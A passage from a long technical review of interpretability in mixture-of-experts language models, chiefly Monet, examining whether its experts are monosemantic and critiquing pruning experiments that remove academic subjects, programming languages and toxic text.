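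A small artificial model gives some support to the idea that more experts help. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and then recover them. They compared a dense network with networks that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension held fewer features. The dense network recovered the features most accurately, but the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

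The improvement occurs because features that go to different experts use different weights, so they can't interfere with each other. This is only partly true in Monet, where experts that have a piece in common share half their weights. The number of stored pieces, 1,024, may therefore be a better measure of how separate the features are than the number of combinations, 262,144. Having many experts also doesn't ensure that each one is free of superposition. In a larger set of runs with ten experts each, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature without superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real language models, which have attention and whose features are much less regular.

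### MoE-X

Like Monet, the language model MoE-X is designed to be interpretable, but its interpretable units are neurons inside fairly wide experts. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed its router to favor experts with few active neurons. They report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than even methods based on sparse autoencoders.

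Some of their tests used chess games, where the position on the board provides a definite answer to what a neuron ought to represent. "Coverage" measures how well the best single neurons match properties of the position, and "reconstruction" how well the neurons together recover it. With two of eight experts active, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* gives these scores:

| Activation function | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
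|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Prefers sparse experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |

Most of the gain in interpretability came from replacing GELU with ReLU, which gives exact zeros where GELU leaves small values. Adding the new router improved interpretability further. Monet's squared ReLU also produces exact zeros, which is consistent with this result. But the evidence comes from chess, where experts can be checked against clear-cut properties of the position, and web text has no equivalent. Automated scores for Monet and MoE-X on the same text, with the same judge, would make the two designs comparable.

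### Would clustering find the same groups?

One researcher raised a more basic objection, based on a project partly inspired by Monet. The researcher trained several sparse mixtures of experts in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. At first, the experts didn't seem to specialise in anything that k-means, a standard clustering method, couldn't also find in the residual stream.

The objection has a mathematical basis. K-means divides vectors into groups by assigning each vector $x$ to the nearest of several centres $c_i$. The squared distance is

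$$\lVert x - c_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,c_i^T x + \lVert c_i\rVert^2.$$

Since $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for all centres, the nearest centre is the one with the largest $c_i^T x - \tfrac12\lVert c_i\rVert^2$. A router picks the expert with the largest $w_i^T x$, which has the same form apart from a constant for each centre. If the vectors of state names already lie close together in the residual stream, a router can send them all to one expert, and that expert's list will look excellent even if the expert has learnt nothing about states.

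Monet's lists of top tokens should have to beat a baseline. One could cluster the token vectors of the matching dense model, list the top tokens for each cluster, and see whether judges prefer Monet's lists without knowing which are which. If they didn't, the lists would be evidence about the residual stream and not about the experts. Monet's experts would still have one advantage over clusters, because one can remove an expert's output.

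The same researcher later qualified the objection, saying that the experts did differ from the residual stream as a whole. The experts picked out more abstract functions, while lasting information such as the text's language or the token's identity stayed in the stream.

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) report results that closely match this qualification. They split each token vector into a part the router can read and a part it can't. For example, if a router has two experts with routing vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it reads only (3, 5, 0) of the token vector (3, 5, 7), so changing the 7 can't change which expert it chooses. In six mixtures of experts with 32 to 128 experts per layer, information about the language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the unreadable part, especially in the middle layers.

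They then ran k-means on each part separately in nine successive layers and grouped the tokens that fell into the same sequence of clusters. Ten tokens from such a group included on average 1.4 distinct tokens when they clustered the whole vector, 1.1 when they clustered the part the router can't read, and 4.3 when they clustered the part it reads. Clustering the whole residual stream thus mostly groups copies of one token, while clustering the part the router reads groups different words with a similar role. This partly answers the objection, at least for these models.

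Ye and colleagues conclude that single experts are polysemantic, and that only the sequence of experts a token visits has a clear meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents visited the same sequence. With 32 experts per layer, three layers allow 32,768 sequences and four allow about a million, so choosing one of Monet's 262,144 composed experts is about as specific as choosing a sequence through three or four such layers. By this measure, a single Monet expert could be monosemantic even though a single gpt-oss expert isn't.

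Their method would need changes before it could work on Monet. The 1.4B model's routers have 1,024 routing vectors for each of eight heads. Those 8,192 vectors are enough to span all 2,048 dimensions of a token vector, so every part of the token vector may affect routing. Monet's fragment experts also fit poorly with the finding that token identity hardly affects routing in the middle of a model. These experts are in layers 13 to 20 of 24, and their routing clearly depends on tokens such as "Ins" or "tort".

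### Meanings that need two experts

Every test so far looks at one expert at a time, apart from the analysis of sequences. Such a test could miss a meaning like "bird" in the example of "dog", "cat" and "bird" from the discussion under *Interpretable by Construction*. Suppose a model uses experts A and B for the three animals, with these activations:

| Animal | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
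| Dog | 10 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 |
| Bird | 6 | 6 |

Expert A's list of highest-scoring inputs contains only dogs and expert B's only cats, so both experts look monosemantic. Yet a neuron in a later layer can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 10)$, which is 0 for dogs, 0 for cats and 2 for birds. The model can therefore recognise birds although no expert's list includes them. Removing expert A to erase the model's knowledge of dogs would also damage its ability to recognise birds.

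If 55 of Monet's experts are active on a token, they form 1,485 pairs, which leaves a lot of room for unexpected joint activity. *Interpretable by Construction* describes a test for this. If two experts are each active on 1% of tokens, chance predicts that both will be active on 100 tokens per million, and a much higher number would be suspicious.

Even among experts that don't share a piece, this test would produce many false positives, because ordinary concepts also occur together. An expert for chemistry and one for medicine would often be active at once without forming a code for anything else. A more informative test would remove A alone, B alone, and both together, and measure the model's predictions each time. For most pairs, the damage from removing both should be close to the sum of the separate damages. Pairs that differ greatly from that sum would be worth examining for a joint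 meaning, though later layers can also cause such a difference when both experts are monosemantic.

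## Removing academic subjects

Lists of top tokens show where an expert is active, but learning what it contributes requires removing it. Park and colleagues sorted the 57 exams of MMLU into the 14 subjects used by a later benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Thirteen are fields such as biology or law, and the last is a mixed category called "other". They then pruned the 1.4B model's biology experts, retested the model on all 14 subjects, and repeated this for each of the other subjects. If the experts hold separate knowledge, pruning the biology experts should lower the biology score and leave the other scores unchanged. The model is probably the VD variant, because the average score before pruning, 35.2%, matches VD's MMLU score and not HD's.

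### Which experts count as biology experts

The researchers compared each expert's routing probability across the 14 subjects. An expert belongs to the subject where this probability is highest, provided it is at least twice the second-highest:

$$p_{(1)} \ge 2\,p_{(2)}.$$

An expert with a routing probability of 0.08% on biology questions, 0.03% on health questions, and less on everything else counts as a biology expert. If the figure for health were 0.05%, the expert would count as a generalist and stay in the model, even though it would be just as active on biology. The rule therefore leaves in place whatever biology has in common with health, which limits how much biology one can remove but also protects the other subjects.

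It also means that no expert can belong to two subjects. Because the groups are separate by definition, only the exam scores can support Park and colleagues' claim that their analyses confirm "mutual exclusivity of knowledge between groups of experts".

The rule assigned a subject to 497,857 of the 1,572,864 expert numbers in the six routing groups, or 32%. The other 68% are generalists. An average subject has 35,561 experts, or 2.3% of the total (2.2% in the paper). In the table, the side effect is the average number of points lost on the other 13 subjects, so a negative number is a gain.

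| Subject | Experts pruned | Score before | Score after | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 39,551 | 40.46 | 35.80 | 0.42 |
| Business | 24,234 | 47.51 | 42.90 | 0.05 |
| Chemistry | 30,155 | 29.56 | 24.08 | 0.28 |
| Computer science | 28,766 | 28.30 | 27.25 | 0.51 |
| Economics | 27,001 | 31.26 | 28.94 | 0.08 |
| Engineering | 24,183 | 33.79 | 29.66 | 0.06 |
| Health | 62,398 | 38.54 | 35.33 | −0.04 |
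| History | 118,407 | 39.29 | 37.16 | 0.21 |
| Law | 47,179 | 32.08 | 31.27 | 0.20 |
| Maths | 17,787 | 25.33 | 22.23 | −0.03 |
| Other | 11,045 | 37.22 | 36.85 | 0.02 |
| Philosophy | 26,863 | 37.86 | 36.35 | 0.24 |
| Physics | 22,594 | 31.30 | 30.09 | 0.28 |
| Psychology | 17,694 | 39.93 | 37.34 | 0.21 |

The number of experts pruned has little to do with how far the score drops. Pruning 7.5% of all experts for history lowered the history score by 2.1 points, while pruning 1.9% for chemistry lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 points. One reason could be that many of the history experts are rarely active. The selection rule uses only the ratio between subjects, so an expert that responds to one rare name in one history question would qualify. Several of MMLU's history exams quote long passages from historical documents, which would supply many rare names. The paper gives the number of these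 experts but not their share of the routing weight on history questions, which would help test this explanation.

Experts with a subject are more common deeper in the model. They make up 24% of the experts in the second routing group and 39% in the fifth. History has more than twice as many experts in the last group as in the first, but computer science has more in the first group than in any other.

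### How much knowledge was there to remove?

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the model either knows an answer or guesses. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

Pruning the biology experts lowers $k$ for biology from 0.206 to 0.144, so the model loses about 30% of its above-chance performance in that subject. The corresponding losses are 20% for business, 15% for history and 11% for law.

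The model scored 25.33 in maths before the removal, a third of a point above the 25 expected from guessing, and 22.23 after it. It showed almost no mathematical knowledge to begin with, so the drop of 3.1 points is no evidence that any was removed. Chemistry fell from 4.6 points above guessing to below it. By the formula, all of the model's chemistry knowledge was removed, but this result is imprecise because MMLU has only about 300 chemistry questions. The 4.6 points amount to about 14 answers, so a difference of seven answers would change the result from "all" to "half".

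Even the know-or-guess formula may overestimate the share of known answers. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested a model on each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The chat version of Gemma 2B answered 44.0% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, which by the formula means about 25% were known. But it answered only 13.5% correctly in every order. Farrell and colleagues used only those questions to test whether they could remove knowledge. Doing the same with Monet would leave few questions in most subjects, but a wrong answer after pruning would be stronger evidence that the pruning had removed knowledge.

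### Six engineering questions

Engineering is the smallest subject, with 145 questions. Its score fell 4.1 points, from 33.79% to 29.66%, which is six fewer correct answers (43 instead of 49).

The paper doesn't report how many answers pruning changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, so it is hard to tell how much a net loss of six answers means. If pruning turned six right answers wrong and changed nothing else, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because six coin tosses all land the same way only once in 32 tries. If pruning turned 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the net loss would still be six, but chance could plausibly explain it, because 26 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about one time in three.

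Score changes in subjects other than the one pruned give a rough idea of the noise. Pruning another subject's experts changed the engineering score by up to three answers. Pruning the health experts raised the computer science score by 1.7 points, while pruning the computer science experts lowered it by 1.05 points.

These gains and losses largely cancel out in the average side effect. Pruning the health experts raised scores in the other 13 subjects by an average of 0.04 points, but the typical change, ignoring direction, was about 0.45 points. Most of that may well be noise, but some changes look systematic. Pruning the chemistry experts lowered the biology score by 2.4 points, pruning the biology experts lowered health by 1.9, and pruning the physics experts lowered chemistry by 1.7. These are neighbouring fields, and an expert can count as a chemistry expert while being up to half as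 active on biology.

Single subjects are therefore weak evidence, but together they are convincing evidence that the rule finds experts that matter more to their own subject than other subjects' experts do. If the assignment of experts to subjects meant nothing, pruning a subject's own experts would damage it more than any of the other 13 prunings for about one subject in 14. In Monet, this happened for 13 of the 14, all except "other", which isn't really a subject.

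### Comparison with three other models

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMoE, on their own dense LLaMA-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, and on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The averages below are calculated from the scores in their appendix. For Gemma, the baseline is the scores with the SAEs already in place. The third column is the average target drop divided by the average margin over 25%, and the last is the number of subjects whose scores fell most when their own units were removed.

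| Model | Average target drop | Average side effect | Share of margin lost on target | Hit hardest by own removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.66 | 0.18 | 26% | 13 of 14 |
| OLMoE | 4.91 | 2.21 | 27% | 6 of 14 |
| Dense | 2.23 | 1.09 | 21% | 3 of 14 |
| Gemma with SAEs | 0.27 | 0.05 | 2% | 2 of 14 |

Removing a subject from Monet harms the other subjects less than removing one from OLMoE or the dense model. For every point lost on the target, the other subjects lost an average of 0.07 points in Monet, 0.45 in OLMoE and 0.49 in the dense model. OLMoE lost nearly twice as many points as Monet on the target subjects, but it also had more to lose, and both models lost the same share of the points they could lose. The dense model lost a slightly smaller share.

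OLMoE did better than Monet on computer science. Removing its computer science expert lowered its score on that subject by 9.5 points, a larger drop than Monet showed on any subject targeted for removal. Its scores on the other subjects fell by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for Monet. So an ordinary mixture of experts can keep at least one subject fairly separate from the rest.

More often, removing an OLMoE expert substantially lowered scores in other subjects. Removing the law expert lowered the law score by 8.0 points and the "other" score by 8.9. Removing the maths expert lowered the physics score by 8.1 points, three times as much as removing the physics expert did.

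### Were the baselines given a fair chance?

OLMoE did poorly partly because of how the researchers chose which experts to remove. No OLMoE expert met the twice-as-high rule for any subject, so they removed the expert that was most often the most active one on a subject's questions. This criterion ignores how active the expert is on other subjects. An expert that is highly active on every subject could be the one chosen for law, and removing it would harm performance on all of them. Monet's rule excludes such experts. A closer equivalent for OLMoE would have been to remove the expert with the highest ratio between its first and second subject, even where that ratio is below two.

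Still, the rule's failure to find any specialised experts in OLMoE is informative, and newer work suggests why. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained an ordinary mixture of 128 experts on OLMoE's data and grouped tokens by how the router treated them. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. An expert for prepositions is about equally useful for law and physics, so it is unlikely to be twice as active on one as on the other. The paper also compared average expert use across web pages on 24 topics. Most pairs of topics had a cosine similarity above 0.6, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

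A second model, EMO, restricts all tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts. Most similarities fell below 0.4, and the groups of tokens now corresponded to topics such as health or US politics. EMO has no more experts than the ordinary model, so a model may not need hundreds of thousands of experts to organise them by subject, at least if its training rewards consistency within a document, which Monet's does not.

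In the dense model, the researchers applied the twice-as-high rule to neurons, using the outputs of the first layer of its feed-forward networks. An average of 6% of neurons qualified per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts. Park and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the dense model's features are entangled. But suppressing almost three times the share of units would probably cause more side effects even if the neurons were as specialised as Monet's experts. Suppressing only the most skewed 2.2% of neurons would have been fairer.

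The rule may also work less well for neurons than for experts. Routing scores are never negative, while the dense model uses GELU, which outputs small negative values for many inputs. A neuron's average activation can therefore be close to zero in every subject, and the ratio of two such averages is mostly noise. Some results are consistent with this. For example, suppressing the dense model's "engineering" neurons raised its engineering score by 2.1 points, or three more correct answers.

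### Gemma hardly changed

In the paper's chart of the results, Gemma looks like the worst case, with losses in nearly every subject whichever one the researchers targeted. They attribute this to incomplete reconstruction by the SAE. Gemma's scores with the SAEs inserted and nothing suppressed, which are in the appendix, confirm this. Business fell from 63.91 to 55.57 with the SAEs inserted, then to 54.35 when the researchers also suppressed the business features. On average, inserting the SAEs lowered scores by 3.9 points, and suppressing a subject's features lowered that subject's score by another 0.27. Suppression changed no target score by as much as two points, and five rose.

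The Gemma experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether SAE features are specific to a subject. If the reconstruction error had been added back, as described earlier, suppression would probably have appeared to do almost nothing to Gemma instead of damaging everything.

One likely reason that suppressing Gemma's features had so little effect is that SAEs with 262,144 features, the number needed to match Monet's expert count, covered only one layer of Gemma, while the researchers pruned Monet's experts in all 24 layers. The suppressed features did not represent knowledge that Gemma adds to the residual stream in other layers.

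The other reason concerns what it means to suppress a feature. The paper doesn't specify the value it used, but the natural choice is zero, and Farrell and colleagues found that zero doesn't work. They studied a feature for evolution and natural selection in the chat version of Gemma 2B, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats:

1. With the feature set to zero wherever it was active, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99.
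2. At −5, very little had changed.
3. Between −10 and −15, the right answer started to lose probability to a wrong one.
4. At around −18 to −20, the wrong answer had a probability above 0.99.

The feature's highest natural activation was about 11, so they had to push it well beyond its normal range in the opposite direction. Setting 10 to 20 features in a single layer to negative values made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B fail a significant share of the biosecurity questions. Park and colleagues' SAE baseline was therefore probably much weaker than it could have been. This could also count in Monet's favour, since setting routing scores to zero was enough to have an effect there. But the two interventions aren't equivalent, because large negative feature values add something new to the model's activations, while pruning only removes something.

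A single setting per model also makes it hard to compare methods, because most methods can produce a larger target drop if larger side effects are allowed. Farrell and colleagues varied the number of features and the size of the negative value, and plotted the target drop against the side effects. A similar test for Monet could vary the factor of two. At a factor of 1.5, more experts would qualify and the biology score should fall further, but the side effects might not stay small, because other subjects would also use the additional experts.

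### Test questions and random experts

The experiment has two gaps that affect how far one can trust even the comparison within Monet.

Park and colleagues probably chose which experts to remove using the same questions they used to test the model. The paper describes sorting MMLU's questions into subjects and comparing routing probabilities between them, and it names no other text for this step. The instructions in their code repository cover reading out routing scores, but not assigning experts to subjects or pruning them.

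This is a problem because each expert is rarely active. If an engineering question has about 100 tokens, the 145 questions have about 14,500 tokens in total. At the rate in the repository's example, an average expert would pass the threshold of 0.01 on about three of them. Whether it counts as an engineering expert then depends on a few words, and pruning it affects the questions that contain those words. The pruned model might do better on new engineering questions with different words, because the experts for those words would remain. Choosing the experts on half of the questions and testing on the other half would show how large this effect is.

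Related experiments did use separate text. Farrell and colleagues chose their features by comparing biosecurity texts with Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues used a small validation set to choose experts for each subject, and found that a single worked example could be enough. But they were looking for the most active of 127 experts in each layer, and one example would give almost no information about most of Monet's 262,144.

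The paper also reports no test with randomly chosen experts. The prunings for other subjects partly serve as a substitute, as in the 13-to-1 comparison, but they are not a random sample. Under the assignment rule, an expert assigned to law is at most half as active on biology as on law. The law experts therefore probably matter less for biology than random experts would, which makes the biology experts look more specialized than they are.

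The ideal control for biology would be a random set of experts with the same total routing weight on biology questions as the 39,551 pruned experts. If removing the random set also lowered the biology score by 4.7 points, the drop would reflect only how much of the layer's output was removed. Pruning the specialised experts would still have one clear advantage if removing the random set did more harm to the other 13 subjects.

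Wang and colleagues included a random baseline in the opposite experiment, in which they kept only a subject's experts. With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about one point and the ordinary model lost more than ten. Random selections soon did no better than guessing as fewer experts were kept. The same test on Monet would complement the pruning by showing whether the biology experts, perhaps together with the generalists, are enough to answer biology questions.

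Exam questions also detect only a narrow range of side effects. If one of the pruned biology experts helps to complete "tortilla" and "tortured", removing it would hardly change MMLU scores. Farrell and colleagues also measured how much worse their altered model predicted 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text, and that test would be easy to add here.

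## Removing programming languages

In their next experiment, "multilingual masking", Park and colleagues removed experts for programming languages such as Python and Java from CodeMonet, the version of Monet trained on program code. They then checked which languages it could still write. The effects were much larger than those for academic subjects. Without its Python experts, CodeMonet almost never produced a working Python program, though it wrote other languages about as well as before.

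### The model and the test

CodeMonet has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens from StarCoderData, a collection that *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) used for an earlier code model. Besides source code, the collection includes bug discussions and records of program changes. Java makes up 11.3% of it, JavaScript 8.4%, PHP and Python 7.9% each, C++ 6.4%, and Lua, a small scripting language, 0.4%.

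The test problems come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each prompt contains the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, usually with examples. The model writes the rest, and the result counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem.

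*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates nearly all of these problems into 18 other languages. Small programs convert the function's first line, the tests and some of the vocabulary, for example changing a Python "list" to a JavaScript "array". A model is therefore tested on almost the same problems in every language. The prompt never includes the language's name, so the model has to infer the language from the notation.

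Park and colleagues report a measure called pass@100. They had CodeMonet write 200 programs for each problem, with a sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes the programs fairly varied. If $c$ of $n$ programs are correct, the problem's score is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the probability that a random selection of $k$ programs contains at least one correct one. With $n = 200$ and $k = 100$, a single correct program earns a problem 0.5, two earn 0.75 and five earn 0.97. The measure shows whether a model can ever solve a problem, and says little about how reliably it does so.

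CodeMonet scored 31.6% on Python. For comparison, Chen and colleagues measured 27.7% for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that was trained mostly on ordinary text.

### What happened to the six languages

The researchers used the six languages in which CodeMonet performed best, and selected experts by how skewed their routing probabilities were, as they had for academic subjects. Each row of the table gives the pass@100 scores, in percent, after the researchers pruned one language's experts:

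| Language pruned | Experts pruned | Python score | C++ score | Java score | JavaScript score | Lua score | PHP score | Average loss on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.64 | 27.39 | 28.74 | 30.40 | 16.97 | 28.17 | – |
| Python | 57,162 | 1.06 | 26.48 | 29.31 | 28.84 | 14.03 | 27.33 | 1.1 |
| C++ | 64,619 | 28.10 | 12.19 | 26.77 | 29.46 | 16.29 | 26.09 | 1.8 |
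| Java | 81,945 | 26.33 | 26.94 | 8.37 | 27.81 | 16.25 | 28.36 | 1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 31.44 | 26.84 | 26.86 | 21.33 | 15.57 | 25.07 | 1.4 |
| Lua | 48,621 | 30.58 | 27.15 | 30.47 | 29.30 | 1.24 | 25.62 | 0.6 |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.63 | 27.07 | 28.31 | 30.90 | 14.97 | 1.55 | 1.1 |

Removing programming languages produced the strongest removal result in the paper. Each of the six languages lost the most when the researchers pruned that language's own experts, with an average loss of 19.6 points, or 72% of the original score. The academic subjects lost only 26% of their margin over guessing. The programming scores need no correction for guessing, because guessing doesn't help with programs. Python scored 1.06% after pruning, so CodeMonet must have failed nearly every problem in all 200 attempts.

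The pruning was no more selective for programming languages than for academic subjects, though. In both cases, the others lost an average of 0.07 points for every point lost on the target.

Pass@100 may also understate the side effects. If 20 of 200 programs for a problem are correct before pruning and five afterwards, the single-attempt success rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, but pass@100 falls only from 1.00 to 0.97. The single-attempt rate could be calculated from the same 200 programs per problem, and it would show whether the other languages are almost unharmed.

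### Why JavaScript survived

JavaScript lost the most experts, 11% of the total, but kept 70% of its score. The amount of training data doesn't explain why it had so many. Java has more data but fewer than half as many experts. Lua has almost as many experts as Python with about a twentieth of the data.

Expert 40,263, one of the JavaScript experts in the paper's appendix, responds to parts of "touchstart" and "SVGMatrix", which programmers use for touch screens and graphics on web pages, and of "gulp" and "Handlebars", two web development tools. The benchmark's short exercises about lists and numbers need none of these. If many of the 175,082 experts are like this one, pruning them would badly damage the model's ability to do web programming, and the benchmark wouldn't detect it.

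The experts that matter for such exercises may not have been pruned. JavaScript shares curly braces and much of its basic notation with Java and C++, so an expert for that notation is unlikely to be twice as active on JavaScript as on those languages. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. C++ kept 45% of its score and Java 29%, while Python, Lua and PHP kept between 3% and 7%. Python marks blocks of code by indentation, Lua closes them with the word "end", and PHP puts a dollar sign in front of every variable.

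The results also depend on the choice of languages. TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript, is in the benchmark but not among the six languages. If it had been, pruning the JavaScript experts would probably have badly damaged performance on TypeScript and raised the average side effect. If the researchers had included TypeScript when they selected experts, fewer would have qualified as JavaScript experts.

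### Why languages separate better than subjects

Almost every line of code gives the router evidence of which language it is written in. Biology and law questions, by contrast, are both in English and share most of their common words, so they use many of the same experts.

The two tests also respond differently to damage. A model with half of the relevant knowledge can often still choose the right letter on an exam, but a single wrong token can make a program fail. If a solution has 50 tokens and the model gets each one right with a probability of 0.99, about 60% of its attempts succeed. At 0.9, about 0.5% do. A moderate drop in accuracy per token can therefore remove nearly the whole score, so the drop of 30.6 points for Python doesn't mean that pruning removed far more knowledge than it did for biology. But programs in the other five languages are just as fragile, and their scores hardly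 changed, so the damage must have been fairly specific to Python.

The researchers didn't repeat this experiment on a dense model or an ordinary mixture of experts, so it is unclear how much of the separation comes from Monet's design and how much from the nature of program code.

### Three completions

The paper shows what CodeMonet wrote for three Python problems before and after losing its Python experts:

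1. The first problem asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The original model compares every pair. The pruned model writes a shell script, a list of commands for the operating system, that starts a database, a web server and the Python web framework Flask.
2. The second asks for the length of a text, in a function named `strlen`. The original model answers `return len(string)`. The pruned model writes a main program in the style of C that calls `strlen` on the two examples from the description, but it never works out a length. The result isn't valid C either, because one line lacks its semicolon.
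3. The third asks for a text's MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The original model uses Python's hashing library correctly. The pruned model adds another example to the description, with a wrong answer, and then begins a copyright notice.

These examples don't show whether the pruned model could still solve the problems. None is a correct solution in the wrong language, but each goes wrong on the first line after the description, so the rest of the failure may follow from that line rather than from an inability to solve the problem. Once the text contains `#!/usr/bin/env bash`, the usual first line of a shell script, the most likely continuation is an ordinary shell script, whatever the problem was. The shell script also has Python and Flask starting together, which suggests that the model still associates the two.

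### Lost knowledge or lost notation?

The result could mean that CodeMonet has lost its knowledge of Python, including what the language's functions do and how its constructs work. It could also mean that CodeMonet retains most of that knowledge but can't use it in its output because it no longer produces the tokens that begin and structure Python code.

On either reading, the model keeps its general programming skill, because it can still solve much the same problems in other languages. The Lua results suggest that the pruned experts may be narrow. If the researchers sampled StarCoderData evenly, CodeMonet was trained on only about 400 million tokens of Lua, yet it solved 17% of the Lua problems. It solved 28% of the PHP problems, with 21 times as much PHP data. Much of its ability to solve Lua problems therefore probably comes from other languages. Pruning the Lua experts still removed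 93% of the Lua score, so they may mainly contribute the ability to write a solution in Lua.

Two Python experts in the appendix also fit the second reading. Expert 32,766 responds to the word "from", which begins a line that imports code. "From" accounts for 22 of its 23 listed tokens, and 18 of the 23 are the first word of a file. Expert 14,661 responds to the end of a quoted text. The next word is `format` in 14 of its 19 examples and `join` in the other five. Neither expert has much to do with solving problems. Knowledge that languages share may be in experts that the selection rule does not select, perhaps including the one that Park and colleagues associate with strings in several languages.

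Notation and knowledge are hard to separate at this level of detail. An expert acts on a token the model has already received and influences its prediction of the next one, so expert 14,661 probably helps predict `format` or `join`. To combine a list of words into one string, Python calls `join` on the separator, while JavaScript calls it on the list. An expert that predicts `join` after a quotation mark therefore contains a small fact about Python.

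The low score is also evidence against the idea that the model only has trouble starting. The whole solution to the second problem is `return len(string)`. If even 5% of the pruned model's 200 attempts began with `return` and the rest of its Python were intact, it should solve the easiest problems several times. A score of 1.06% means it hardly ever did, so either it almost never starts correctly or the damage continues after the first word.

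### Changing the language without pruning

Experiments on ordinary dense models show that a model's choice of programming language can be partly separate from its programming skill. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) averaged a model's activations on prompts for one language, subtracted the average for another, and added a multiple of the difference to every token's vector at one layer. For Python and C++, they used MultiPL-E problems with the function's first line and other clues to the language removed. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters preferred Python by default, and the added vector shifted them towards C++, though less completely in some than in others. The vector often had an effect even when the prompt asked for the other language.

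Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge which language each program was in, and didn't fully measure whether the programs worked. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It asked a model to restate a given Python program and used a similar vector to make the model write it in JavaScript instead. Most of the steering methods it compared produced some valid translations, so steering can change a program's language while keeping its content.

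Pruning might work partly in the same way, by pushing CodeMonet away from Python. If so, adding a vector that points towards Python should restore much of the lost score. A simpler test is to give the pruned model the first one or two lines of a correct solution. If it has only lost the ability to start a program, it should finish this one about as often as the original model. MultiPL-E's software would help because it records whether a program failed with a syntax error or ran and gave a wrong result.

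A translation test would separate the two readings most clearly, because the model would have to read Python but not write it. Each prompt would contain a correct Python solution followed by the first line of the same function in Java. Removing CodeMonet's Python experts hardly changed its Java score, so difficulty writing Java couldn't explain a failure. If the Python solution raises the pruned model's Java score as much as the original model's, the pruned model can still interpret Python and has mainly lost the ability to write it. If only the original model improves, pruning has also removed knowledge of what Python code means.

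## Reducing toxic text

Park and colleagues' last removal experiment targets insults, swearing and hate speech. For academic subjects and programming languages, they could compare routing between labelled categories. Toxicity is a matter of degree, so they instead looked for experts whose routing scores rise and fall with the toxicity of the text. Removing about one expert in 25 made the model less likely to write toxic text and barely lowered its benchmark scores, but larger reductions in toxicity clearly lowered them.

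### Scoring experts against toxicity

The researchers ran the model on toxic prompts and recorded each expert's routing score next to a toxicity score between 0 and 1. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two. If $g_t$ is an expert's routing score on token $t$, $s_t$ is the toxicity score, and bars mark averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}.$$

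The correlation is 1 when the two always rise together in proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The researchers pruned every expert whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

The four toxic experts in the paper's appendix have correlations between 0.32 and 0.35, so toxicity accounts for only 10 to 13% of the variation in their scores. But a rarely active expert can't reach a high correlation, however specialised it is. Suppose half of all tokens are toxic, and an expert is active on 2% of tokens, all of them toxic. Its correlation is only 0.14 because it is inactive on 96% of the toxic tokens. If it were active on 0.1% of tokens, the correlation would be 0.03 and the expert would stay in the model even at the lowest threshold. The method is therefore more likely to remove experts for common offensive words than experts for rare ones.

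Charts in the appendix plot routing scores against "the toxicity score of the token". The paper doesn't explain whether this score is for the token alone or for the passage around it. Scoring tokens alone might find few experts except those active on offensive words, while scoring passages could also find experts active in the lead-up to an insult.

### Two tests

For the first test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half. They scored the results with the Perspective API, an automated service from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. About 1,200 of the prompts led all five unmodified models they tested to write something that scored 0.9.

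*DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, used these hard prompts and 1,200 non-toxic ones, and Park and colleagues followed its protocol. Monet generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or higher.

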